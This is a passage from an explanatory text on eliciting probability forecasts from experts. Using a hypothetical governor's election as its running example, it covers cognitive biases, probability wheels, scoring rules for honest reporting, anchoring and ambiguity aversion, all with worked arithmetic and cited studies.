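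General experience did not help either. People with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse with structured analogies than people with less. Green, in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts from unaided experts with 169 from novices and found that the experts hardly beat the novices and that neither group did much better than guessing. An expert's contribution to structured analogies is a memory of particular cases, which is easy to check for by asking.

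In a later test, *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014), people forecast the impact of events such as conflicts and epidemics, and structured analogies improved accuracy by 8.4% on average over unaided judgment. The task was different, so this doesn't repeat the original experiment, but it suggests that a modest gain is a safer expectation than a jump to 60%. For conflicts, role playing may work better than recalling cases. It cut errors by 47% in an earlier study by Green, against 39% for analogies from experts who could recall at least two, according to *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release from the professional society INFORMS.

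The procedure predicts an outcome but doesn't give its probability. Suppose the expert on Rivera recalls a governor rated 8 for similarity who won, one rated 5 who lost and one rated 3 who won. The rule forecasts a win. A natural way to get a probability is to divide the winners' similarity points by the total, which gives Rivera 11/16, or 69%. Green and Armstrong tried similarity-weighted rules of this general kind and got 39% or 40% of outcomes right, compared with 46% using the closest case alone. But they were counting correct picks, and a rule that picks the winner less often can still give more sensible probabilities, so their results don't show whether a figure like 69% would be well calibrated.

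### Estimation by parts

An expert can also split a question into pieces and estimate each one, which helps only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. Shafer and Tversky give the example of guessing how many eggs American farms produce each day. Most people have some idea how many people live in the country and how many eggs a person eats, so they can multiply those and add something for waste and exports. They will do worse if they multiply the number of chickens by the eggs each one lays, because most people have no idea how many chickens there are.

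For probabilities, the usual method is to list what might happen along the way, making sure that exactly one item on the list must occur. If B₁, B₂ and so on are those possibilities, then

P(win) = P(B₁) × P(win | B₁) + P(B₂) × P(win | B₂) + …,

where P(win | B₁) is the probability of winning if B₁ happens. The spectator who watched Curt Langley start his race unusually fast used three possibilities:

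| What Langley does | Probability | Probability that he then wins | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps up his pace | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.760 |
| Soon slows down | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| Collapses near the end | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.870 |

For each piece, she needs only some of what she knows. Langley's steady character and hard training are relevant to whether he will keep up his pace. Once she supposes that he slows down, she can set those facts aside and think about Cowan, the swimmer behind him.

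She knew almost nothing about Cowan, so Shafer and Tversky offer a second version of the estimate that uses a reference class, treating him as a swimmer picked at random from the league. Perhaps 10% of these swimmers could speed up in the second half of such a race, 70% could hold their pace and 20% would have to slow down. Combining these three possibilities with four for Langley produces twelve situations, each with its own probability that Langley wins. His overall probability of winning is 0.88, almost the same as before. Shafer and Tversky liked the clearer treatment of Cowan but were less comfortable with the twelve new numbers, some of which they called "pure speculation". The second version also assumes that Langley's strategy was unrelated to Cowan's ability, which would be wrong if Langley had started fast because he feared Cowan.

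How much harm a bad guess does depends on how the pieces fit together. The swimmer's total is a weighted average. If all three probabilities of winning are five points too high, the answer is five points too high, and if some are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel. A chain of steps that must all happen is more dangerous. Suppose a strategist says that Rivera will win only if five things go right, and each really has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones have. The probability of all five is

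0.9⁵ = 0.59.

If the strategist puts each step at 95%, the answer becomes 0.77, so an error of five points at each step produces an error of 18 points in the answer. The opposite mistake is also common. If one of the five steps is a union endorsement and Rivera could win without it, multiplying by its probability makes the answer too low.

The search for the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968 shows how useful splitting can be. Naval experts wrote nine scenarios for the accident, gave each a probability, and combined these with their uncertainty about the vessel's course and speed to get a probability for each of about 400 squares of ocean floor. They searched the most likely squares first and lowered a square's probability whenever they found nothing there. They found the submarine in October, after about five months. However, they had overestimated their chance of spotting *Scorpion* when they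 searched the right square. Such an error makes searchers give up on a square too soon. They could go back to it, but an expert who gives a single probability for an election has no similar way to correct a mistake.

### Neglected base rates

The frequency in a reference class is also called a base rate, and people tend to give it too little weight when a case resembles something familiar. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the example of a child who seems like a typical member of some profession. People predicting the child's career may rely too much on the resemblance and forget how few people enter that profession.

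Judging by resemblance can give the opposite answer to judging by frequency. Tversky and Kahneman asked subjects whether being divorced more than four times or voting Democratic was more representative of a Hollywood actress, and 65% chose the divorces. When they asked a different group which was more common among actresses, 83% chose voting Democratic. People can evidently judge frequency when asked about it directly, but they may otherwise judge resemblance instead without noticing.

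Ignoring the base rate can make a bad poll look much worse than it is. Suppose that 60% of governors who go on to lose are behind in a summer poll, compared with 20% of those who go on to win, and that Rivera is behind. Someone who considers only how much Rivera resembles past losers will put the odds at three to one against, a 25% chance of winning. But incumbents in the region win 68% of the time, so the odds should start at 68 to 32 in Rivera's favour. Dividing them by three to account for the poll gives a 41% chance.

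The simplest precaution is to write down the base rate before discussing the case. The interview procedure in Staël von Holstein and Matheson's manual includes a stage for balancing general against specific information before the expert gives any numbers.

### Availability

Even an expert who wants a base rate may count the wrong cases. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to list seven-letter words. Those looking for words ending in "ing" listed 6.4 on average, and those looking for words with "n" as the sixth letter listed 2.9, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Other students estimated how many such words would appear in four pages of a novel, and their median estimates were 13.4 for the "ing" words and 4.7 for the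 larger group that contains them.

Political upsets, like words ending in "ing", are easy to recall, which can make them seem more common than they are. An expert can probably name several sitting governors who suffered shocking defeats, but may struggle to name any who won comfortably in a dull year. Using every race on an official list for a fixed region and period avoids this bias. Structured analogies are more prone to it because they depend on the cases experts remember. Asking for more cases may help, but experts draw those from memory too.

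### Scenarios that seem likelier than their parts

A detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one, even though every added detail is another thing that has to be true. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy.

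The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore had another group rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gave them less reason to read it that way, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When the plain statement was changed to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, the figure fell to 57%. So this misunderstanding may explain some of the errors, but hardly all of them.

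Experts, too, can mistakenly judge a combination of events likelier than one of those events alone. Doctors did so in an average of 91% of direct comparisons, for instance by ranking partial paralysis together with shortness of breath as likelier than partial paralysis alone in a patient with a blood clot in the lungs. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, one group of participants gave a geometric mean probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave a geometric mean of 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. No individual forecaster was inconsistent, and those who saw the shorter question may not have thought of Poland. But a client who received both answers would have been told that the narrower event was more than three times as likely as the broader one.

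Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce such errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make them in ordinary forecasting. They are still a reason to distrust a scenario whose appeal is that it is coherent. Scenarios also tend to favour success over failure, because each step of a plan looks likely and few people add up the many separate ways it could fail, each of which looks unlikely.

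Some simple changes to the questions reduce errors considerably. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of students made it higher. This fell to 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25% when the questions asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes.

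An interviewer can use the same approach for Rivera by asking how many of 100 governors in this position would face an indictment, how many would lose, and how many would be indicted and lose. The third number can't be larger than either of the others, and an expert who says 10, 35 and 15 will probably notice the mistake once the numbers are side by side. It is still worth checking the answers rather than relying on the wording alone. The error was much more persistent in the Linda problem than in the health survey. Even when Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller.

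## Asking for the number, directly or with a chance device

The expert's note on past races ends with an estimate of 65% if Rivera stays in the race. But that figure came from a calculation, and the expert may not quite believe it. An interviewer can test it by asking again in a way that needs no arithmetic. In the best-known method, the expert chooses between a bet on Rivera and a bet on a chance device.

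### The probability wheel

Staël von Holstein and Matheson used a wheel with an orange sector, a blue sector and a fixed pointer. The interviewer can make the orange sector any size, and the chance that the wheel stops with orange at the pointer equals the orange share of the wheel.

For Rivera, the interviewer offers two bets. One pays $100 if Rivera wins, and the other pays $100 if the wheel stops on orange. Both pay on the same day after the election, and both are off if Rivera withdraws. A session might go like this:

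| Orange share of the wheel | Expert's choice | Where this puts the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Rivera | Above 50% |
| 80% | Wheel | Between 50% and 80% |
| 60% | Rivera | Between 60% and 80% |
| 70% | Wheel | Between 60% and 70% |
| 65% | Cannot choose | About 65% |

The matching probability is the share at which the expert cannot choose, here 65%. The session starts with an orange sector that is much too small, followed by one that is much too large, because Staël von Holstein and Matheson found that two easy choices make people comfortable with the task.

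With the wheel, the expert never has to name a number. The SRI group found in its consulting work, not in an experiment, that most people had difficulty stating probabilities directly, and that many who preferred to do so later had little confidence in their first answers. The wheel also keeps both colours in view, so the expert can see that a bigger chance for Rivera means a smaller one for everybody else. The group knew of alternatives, such as a bar with a sliding marker or an imaginary urn of 1,000 balls, but clients found the wheel easier to picture.

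The expert may be unable to choose across a range of sector sizes. They might be just as undecided at 63% or 68%, and an interviewer who changes the sector five points at a time will always end up with a multiple of five. The interviewer can easily look for the edges of the range by asking where the expert starts to have a clear preference.

The wheel is also slow for models that need many probabilities. At two minutes per question, eliciting 4,000 probabilities would take more than 130 hours.

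### Why the prizes are equal

Let p be the expert's probability that Rivera wins and q the orange share of the wheel. Let U be the value the expert puts on having the $100, and V the value of not having it. The two bets are worth

Rivera: pU + (1 − p)V

wheel: qU + (1 − q)V

and the difference between them is (p − q)(U − V). Since the expert would rather have the money, U − V is positive, so the bets are equally good only when p = q. It makes no difference how much the expert likes money or dislikes risk.

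Unlike the wheel setting, a cash price depends on how the expert values money. Suppose an expert with no other money values a sum by its square root, so that $100 is worth 10 units. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.65 is then worth 6.5 units, the same as $42.25 in cash. Reading that price as a probability would give Rivera 42%, but the same expert would stop the wheel at 65%.

The argument still needs several things to be true:

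- The prize is worth the same to the expert whether Rivera wins or loses.
- The expert cares about winning the prize and not about which bet it comes from.
- The expert has no taste for or against ambiguity. Someone who prefers chances they can see may switch to the wheel at 60% while believing that Rivera has a 65% chance.
- The expert trusts the wheel and trusts the interviewer to pay.

A stake in the election breaks the first condition. Suppose the expert will get a job if Rivera wins, and extra money would then be worth half as much to them. The bet on Rivera pays only if Rivera wins, so its value is 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. The wheel can pay whoever wins, so its value is q × (0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 1) = 0.675q. The two values are equal at q = 0.48, which is 17 percentage points below the expert's actual probability of 0.65. For most people $100 is too little for this effect to matter much, but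 the effect is a reason to keep the prize small.

The second condition can fail when people bet on themselves. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020) estimated that matching raised people's reported beliefs about their own performance 18% above their true beliefs, because people liked bets they had some control over.

### Very small and very large probabilities

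Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend the wheel for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, because people have trouble telling very small sectors apart. A 1% sector is only 3.6 degrees wide, and a 0.1% sector is 0.36 degrees. For example, the wheel would not help an expert decide whether the chance that a court will overturn the certified result of the Rivera race is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

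One substitute is to compare the event with something whose small chance is known, such as ten heads in a row (1 in 1,024). The manual also suggests poker hands, but it puts the chance of a royal flush at roughly 1 in 65,000, when the correct figure for five cards dealt from a full deck is 1 in 649,740. Experts may also have a poor sense of how rare a royal flush is, since even a handbook on probability was wrong by a factor of ten. A safer device is a sheet of graph paper with 1,000 squares on each side. If someone picks one square at random, a marked block of 500 squares has a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing it, and the expert can see how small the block is.

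Asking for fractions also helps, because people find it easier to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 than 0.01 from 0.001.

But the SRI group usually had more success splitting the rare event into steps that were not rare. The expert might give a 10% chance that the margin is under half a point, a 20% chance that the loser then challenges enough ballots to matter, and a 10% chance that the court then reverses the result. The wheel can show each of these probabilities, and multiplying them gives 0.002, or 1 in 500. The errors multiply too, so the result indicates little more than the order of magnitude.

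### Numbers, odds and words

Many experts are used to percentages, and an interviewer can ask them for one directly. Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise using whichever form the expert knows best, though they prefer to start with the wheel and move to direct questions once both methods seem to give the same answers.

Odds of m to n in favour of an event correspond to a probability of m/(m + n), so 65% is 13 to 7. Few people would think of "13 to 7", and would more likely say "two to one", which is about 67%. Odds are more useful near the ends of the probability scale, where a change from 98% to 99% looks trivial but roughly doubles the odds (49 to 1 becomes 99 to 1).

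Early answers about odds may be unreliable. The marketing man who gave sales above 3,000 one chance in ten later used the wheel and gave sales above 2,500 a 5% chance. Sales above 3,000 are also above 2,500, so the two answers cannot both be right. The interviewer told him that early answers about odds often overstate the chance of extreme results, and the man lowered his first figure to less than one in twenty.

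Experts may find it easier to say "probably" than to give a number, but verbal probabilities are harder to use. If an expert says Rivera will "probably" win, one client may take that to mean 55% and another 85%. The forecast also can't be given a Brier score, which requires a number. The SRI manual uses verbal answers mainly to describe outcomes. An expert might talk about a "comfortable" win, a "narrow" win and a defeat, and the interviewer would then ask what margin counts as comfortable and how likely each result is.

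### Ranges

Some procedures have experts give a range before a single number. In the IDEA protocol, a method for questioning groups of experts, each expert gives the lowest plausible probability of an event, then the highest, then a best estimate. The expert on Rivera might answer 50%, 78% and 65%. This order makes the expert think about reasons for both a low and a high figure before settling on a best estimate.

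It is hard to say exactly what the 50% and 78% mean, and the election will not show whether they were right, because both a win and a loss for Rivera are compatible with any range that excludes 0 and 100%. The range is still informative. If two experts both say 65%, the one who adds "somewhere from 60% to 70%" probably expects new information to matter less than the one who adds "somewhere from 30% to 90%".

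A range for a quantity, such as Rivera's share of the vote, is different because the result can fall inside or outside it. For quantities, the IDEA protocol adds a fourth question about how confident the expert is that the range contains the true value. If experts say 80% each time, about 80% of their ranges should contain it.

Usually fewer do, and Jack Soll and colleagues found a reason. They asked people for whole probability distributions, which meant spreading 100% over the possible values of something. People's distributions were about as spread out as the real values, which would be right for someone who knew the real distribution. People were aware that they did not know it, but they did not spread their probabilities further to allow for this.

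For example, suppose the vote shares of governors like Rivera have a standard deviation of 4 points around their average. The expert is also unsure what that average is, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two sources of error are independent, the total is

√(4² + 3²) = 5 points.

An expert who considers only how much governors differ will give an 80% range of about 5.1 points either side of the best estimate, when it should be 6.4 points. If both distributions are normal, the narrower range will contain the result only about 69% of the time. An interviewer can ask about the two kinds of uncertainty separately and combine them afterwards, so the expert doesn't have to.

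The interviewer can also fix a value and ask for its probability ("How likely is it that Rivera gets less than 48%?") or fix a probability and ask for the value ("What vote share has a 25% chance of being too high?"). *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* reports an experiment in which fixing the value was slightly but consistently better. It gave more accurate answers, took a little less time, and most participants preferred it.

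Staël von Holstein and Matheson also fix the value first. They leave until later a technique in which the expert repeatedly splits the possible values into two parts that seem equally likely. The first split gives the median and the next two give the quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters. The marketing man gave a median of 1,200 machines and quartiles of 1,000 and 1,400. That implied a 25% chance of sales below 1,000, but he put it at 35% when he returned to the wheel. People tend not to move far enough from a middle value once they have settled on it, so the manual advises against asking for the median at the start.

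Splitting is even worse for rare events. Ten successive halvings should isolate an event with a chance of about 1 in 1,000, but if each "half" really contains 55% of the probability, the event is 2.6 times as likely as that.

### Paying for honest answers

The prizes in the SRI interview are imaginary. Experimental economists usually prefer real prizes and a payment rule under which people do best by reporting their probabilities honestly.

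Paying people according to their Brier score can lead those who dislike risk to misreport their probabilities. Honesty minimises the expected score, but these people care about more than their average payment. Suppose an analyst pays $100 × (1 − Brier score). An expert who believes that Rivera has a 65% chance of winning and values money by its square root does best to report about 61%. This makes the payments for a win and a loss more equal, which the expert prefers despite the slightly lower average.

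The matching mechanism replaces the wheel with a single question. Several researchers, including Edi Karni in 2009, proposed versions of it, and economists often call it the stochastic Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, or BDM. The expert reports a probability r. A computer then draws a number x at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If x is greater than r, the expert gets a bet that wins the prize with chance x. Otherwise the expert gets the bet on Rivera.

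Suppose the expert believes 65% but reports 80%, and the computer draws 0.70. The expert is now stuck with a bet on Rivera, worth a 65% chance, and has missed one worth 70%. Reporting too low a number causes the opposite mistake. If p is what the expert believes, the overall chance of winning the prize is

rp + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2,

which is highest when r = p. There is only one prize, so the expert's attitude to risk cancels out as it does with the wheel.

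The binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui popularised in 2013, also pays a single prize. It uses the Brier score to set the chance of winning it. If Rivera wins, the expert gets the prize with chance 1 − (1 − r)², and if Rivera loses, with chance 1 − r². An expert who believes and reports 65% therefore has an 88% chance of the prize if Rivera wins and a 58% chance if Rivera loses. Overall, the chance is

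1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²,

or 77% for the honest report.

Both formulas reward an honest report only slightly more than a mildly dishonest one. Under the binarized rule, a report that is wrong by 10 percentage points lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents if the prize is $8. Under the matching mechanism, the loss is half as much.

Payment can also affect what people choose to be asked about. Suppose a quiz question has four possible answers, and a contestant has to pick one and report how likely it is to be right. Under the binarized rule, a contestant who is unsure of the right answer but certain that one option is wrong can pick that option, report 0% and win the prize for sure. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, work out when a researcher can reward honest answers about a choice without distorting the choice, and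 design variants of the matching mechanism for such cases. The problem doesn't arise for Rivera as long as the analyst chooses the question.

### Do the payments work?

Paid methods have not clearly produced more accurate probabilities than simply asking. *Belief elicitation* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) compared five paid methods with unpaid questions about what the other player would do in a simple two-player game. The unpaid answers were just as accurate, and their probabilities for an event and its opposite were just as close to adding up to 100%. The paid answers better predicted participants' own choices in the game, which is useful to an economist who wants to explain people's choices but less useful to a client who wants an election forecast.

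*In search of good probability assessors* (Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud, 2016) compared ways of asking people how confident they were in their own answers to a cognitive task and a perceptual task. Matching worked best overall, particularly at eliciting different probabilities for right and wrong answers. Scoring people with a quadratic rule like Brier's reduced overconfidence. But unpaid questions also produced accurate beliefs, so the results support matching more than payment in general.

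Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that the binarized rule can make answers worse. They told students in Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would pick a red urn rather than a blue one, such as 8 in 10. The students then reported how likely it was that the computer had picked red, which only required repeating the number they had been given.

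The three groups below worked under the same payment rule, with an $8 prize, and all learned that an honest answer gave the best chance of winning. They differed in what else they knew about the rule.

| What participants knew about the payment | Wrong reports | Wrong reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
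| The exact chances, plus a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Knowing the details roughly doubled the share of wrong reports, and most of the additional errors were towards 50%. The payment table helps explain why. When the chance of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. That looks better to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue, and it lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, from 84% to 83%. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had stayed at or near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whether the urn was red or blue.

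The calculator helped, so part of the problem was probably that people could not combine the two chances in their heads. But when Danz and colleagues showed people the pairs of winning chances without asking for any belief, most still failed to pick the best pair, again leaning towards the middle.

The bias can change a study's conclusions. The same researchers repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, which had found that men were more overconfident than women. They found the same gap among participants who did not see the details of the rule, but not among those who saw them on screen.

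Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. Their result makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it doesn't show that other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned a test with 140 new participants at a conference, but only eight took part.

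Online tests give some independent support. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, assigned 470 Americans to a flat fee, the matching mechanism or the binarized rule, and asked them about dice and other random events with known chances. Average accuracy was the same in all three groups, though people with less education did better with the matching mechanism and the binarized rule than with the flat fee. But Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than unpaid questions, and the matching mechanism to somewhat larger ones. Both methods also took people more time and effort. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research network that published the paper, people who were good with numbers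 made fewer errors under the matching mechanism, but not under the binarized rule.

The matching mechanism may work better in a form closer to the original wheel. In a "clock" version, the chance on the device changes step by step and the participant decides when to stop, without stating a number at the start. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* reports that this version is more accurate when enough participants do not understand the mechanism.

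Danz and colleagues, however, cite earlier experiments in which paid methods did better than unpaid questions. In the tests that used urns and dice, people could answer accurately by repeating or working out a known chance. An expert on Rivera has to weigh polls, money and past races. Payment might encourage more effort on that task, or it might make no difference, since a serious expert is probably already trying.

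A small prize is also unlikely to overcome a strong reason to mislead. Rivera's campaign manager, for example, will not give up a useful headline for 8 cents. Staël von Holstein and Matheson doubted that scoring rules would have much effect inside a company, because the rewards people already face there are much larger.

For one expert and one election, an unpaid question followed by a few choices on the wheel is a sensible default. If the analyst pays, it seems better to explain that honesty gives the best chance of the prize and to offer the formula only to those who ask. Only one of the 60 participants who weren't given the formula upfront asked for it.

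### Anchors

People often start from whatever number is at hand and do not move far enough from it, a tendency known as anchoring. The number can come from a business plan, last year's result or the interviewer. An interviewer who opens with "The markets have Rivera at 75%. What do you think?" will probably get a higher answer than one who doesn't mention the markets. Even the units can matter. According to Staël von Holstein and Matheson, people asked to answer in millions of dollars tend to give too low a figure when the true value is in the billions.

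*Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) found that people's reports depend on an uninformative default created by the design of the question, even when payment gives them good incentives. The effect appeared in laboratory tasks, sports betting and official surveys of expected inflation.

An analyst with many respondents can measure the pull of an anchor. Suppose half of a large group, chosen at random, uses a slider that starts at 30%, and the other half uses one that starts at 70%. Their average answers for Rivera are 56% and 66%. If everyone gives the starting point a weight w and their own belief a weight 1 − w, then

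w = (66 − 56) / (70 − 30) = 0.25.

Removing that weight from either average gives a belief of about 65%. This correction is impossible with a single expert, so the interviewer has to rely on precautions. The main precaution in the SRI manual is again to have the expert look back from an imagined future. For a yes-or-no question, the expert describes one way Rivera could win and one way Rivera could lose. Wheel sessions also need care, because the first setting is a number the expert sees.

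### Fifty-fifty

The answer "50%" is especially hard to interpret. One expert may give it after studying the race closely and concluding that it is even, while another may know nothing about the race and use "fifty-fifty" to mean "no idea".

Some questionnaires encourage the confusion. Burdea and Woon told participants that 50 on their scale meant "You are totally uncertain". On quiz questions, answers of exactly 50% were most common among people on a flat fee and least common under the binarized rule. This need not contradict the pull towards the centre in the urn experiment, because the tasks were different. Repeating a known chance takes no thought, so the payment rule could only distract people in that experiment. With a quiz question, a reward may persuade someone to think a little longer instead of leaving the slider in the middle.

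Having no idea is not a good reason to say 50%. Someone who has never heard of Rivera but knows that 68% of incumbents in the region win should say about 68%. If four candidates seem equally strong, each has a 25% chance.

The distinction matters most when someone averages the answers. If six experts give Rivera 75% and four say 50% because they have no idea, the average is 65%. Ten informed experts who all think 65% would produce the same average, but here everyone with an opinion said 75%. The simplest remedy is to ask anyone who answers 50%, "Do you think a win and a loss are equally likely, or are you unsure what to say?"

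### Rounding

Most people round their probabilities to multiples of 5% or 10%. This does little harm in the middle of the scale. If an expert believes p and reports r, rounding adds (r − p)² to the expected Brier score. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves the answer by at most 2.5 percentage points, so for a 65% forecast it adds at most about 0.0006 to an expected score of about 0.23.

Rounding can ruin an answer near 0 or 1. An expert who rounds to the nearest 5% will report 0% for an event with a 2% chance, and a client may then ignore that event. Rounding can also hide a real difference between questions, such as the three-point difference that depends on how the question treats Rivera's withdrawal.

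### Checking the answer

The easiest check is to ask about the opposite event. After the expert gives Rivera a 65% chance of winning, the interviewer waits a while and then asks how likely Rivera is to lose. If the expert says 45% instead of 35%, the interviewer could scale the two figures down to 59% and 41%, but it is better to ask what the expert was thinking about each time. The expert may have thought of a scandal only when asked the second question.

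This check can also catch the interviewer's mistakes. Early in Staël von Holstein and Matheson's sample interview, the marketing man is indifferent between betting on orange on a wheel that is 45% orange and betting that sales will be above 1,000. This implies a 45% chance that sales will be above 1,000, but the interviewer records it as the chance that they will be *below* 1,000. A question about the opposite bet would have exposed the mistake.

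The same interview shows how much an answer can change. When the interviewer returned to the bet on sales above 1,000, the man's indifference point had risen from 45% to 65%. Moments earlier he had preferred the wheel when it was 60% orange, so he should have preferred it even more strongly at 65%. He had thought a good deal about the market between the two answers, and the later one may be better, but an interviewer who had stopped after the first would have recorded 45%.

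Repeating a question can therefore be worth the time, either in a different format or in the same format later. Whitcomb and colleagues studied the reliability of probability judgments across response formats and over time. If the expert says 65% directly but stops at 58% on the wheel a minute later, the format probably caused the difference. If the expert gives 65% on the wheel today and 58% on the wheel next week, the interviewer should ask whether there has been any news about the race. If there hasn't, the seven-point difference is a rough measure of how much the expert's answers vary without new information.

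The expert should not see the earlier answers while giving new ones. In the SRI procedure, the interviewer plots each answer out of the expert's sight, because people who can see the points try to make the next one fit. The two of them look at the graph together only at the end, when they discuss the contradictions. An expert who remembers saying 65% can simply say it again, so repeating a question works best after other questions or in a different format. Consistent answers can still be wrong. An expert who gives Rivera a 95% chance of winning on the wheel, 95% when asked directly and a 5% chance of losing passes every check in this section, even if the governor's real chances are different.

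## Whether people treat their own probability like an equal chance

An expert who gives Rivera a 65% chance of winning should find a bet on Rivera as attractive as a bet on a wheel that is 65% orange. In experiments, people often clearly prefer one bet to the other, and which one they prefer depends largely on how much they feel they know about the subject. An honest expert may therefore say 65% when asked directly but find the two bets equally attractive when the wheel is 58% or 72% orange, without having changed their mind about the race.

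### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and the other holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportion. A player chooses an urn, names a colour, draws a ball without looking and wins $20 if the ball is that colour. Ellsberg argued that people would prefer the known urn whichever colour they named, and many experiments later confirmed this.

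If people chose between bets purely by probability, this pattern would be impossible. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think that the chance of red in the unknown urn is below 0.5. Someone who also prefers it when betting on green must think the same about green. For the unknown urn, then,

P(red) + P(green) < 1.

But every ball is red or green, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. Whatever the player believes about the mixture, one colour or the other must be at least as good a bet in the unknown urn as in the known one.

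A wheel would turn this preference into numbers that are too low. The player might settle on 42% for red and again on 42% for green, yet say "50%" when asked directly about either. Wakker, in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*, concludes that such matching probabilities cannot measure belief alone if beliefs in an event and its opposite should add up to 1. They also reflect a dislike of betting on unknown chances, which economists call ambiguity aversion. The interviewer has recorded that dislike as part of the probability, whether or not it is rational.

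People's dislike of ambiguity is often mild. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three assets. One asset had a known one-in-three chance of paying, while the other two had unknown chances that added up to two in three. People could avoid the ambiguity by holding equal amounts of the two uncertain assets, so their choices showed how much they disliked it. On average they were only slightly averse to ambiguity. A model with ambiguity aversion best described 43% of them, but a model in which people treat all three payoffs as equally likely was a better fit for 45%. A single correction applied to everybody would therefore be wrong for many of them.

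These were still chance devices with some of the odds hidden. Nobody can be an expert on the unknown urn the way someone can be an expert on a governor's race.

### Betting on what one knows

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, tested whether ambiguity aversion extends to people's own judgments. Their competence hypothesis is that when two bets seem equally likely to win, people prefer the one on a subject they feel they understand and avoid one on a subject they feel ignorant about.

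In the first of their five experiments, 55 students answered 30 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history and sports, and estimated how likely each of their answers was to be right. They then chose between betting on their answer and betting on a draw from a bag of 100 numbered poker chips. A student who was 75% sure, for example, could bet on the answer or on drawing a chip numbered 1 to 75. The table gives the share of choices that favoured the student's own answer.

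| Stated probability | Students playing for cash | Students playing for course credit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 29% | 22% |
| 50% to 75% | 42% | 43% |
| 75% to 100% | 55% | 69% |

The figures rose with students' confidence, as the competence hypothesis predicts if students felt more knowledgeable about the questions on which they were more confident. Ambiguity aversion alone would have kept every figure below 50%, because a person's confidence in an answer is always vaguer than a count of chips. A general dislike of lotteries would have kept them all above 50%. If students had privately treated their high probabilities as too high and their low ones as too low, the figures would have fallen as confidence rose.

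That condition is a weakness, because the experiment did not measure knowledge separately from confidence. Heath and Tversky measured them separately in August 1988, when they gave a one-page questionnaire to 100 volunteer workers at the Republican National Convention in New Orleans. Each volunteer judged how likely George Bush was to carry each of 13 states in the presidential election, and rated their own knowledge of each state on a five-point scale. The volunteers also said whether they would rather bet on their prediction or on a lottery with the same chance of winning as they had given that prediction.

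The volunteers favoured their predictions over the lotteries more often as the probability rose and, at any given probability, more often for states they felt they knew well. For their home states, 70% chose the prediction. The predictions they chose to bet on came true 78% of the time, and the lotteries they chose would have won 80% of the time, so they gained nothing by favouring their predictions. The gap was wider in a parallel study of 20 students predicting football games, where the chosen predictions came true 64% of the time and the chosen lotteries would have won 73% of the time.

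People working at a party's convention may enjoy backing its candidate. That could raise the number of bets on Bush, but it doesn't easily explain why knowledge affected their bets, unless the volunteers knew most about the states where they most wanted Bush to win. Knowledge had the same effect on the students predicting football games, who chose for themselves which team to back.

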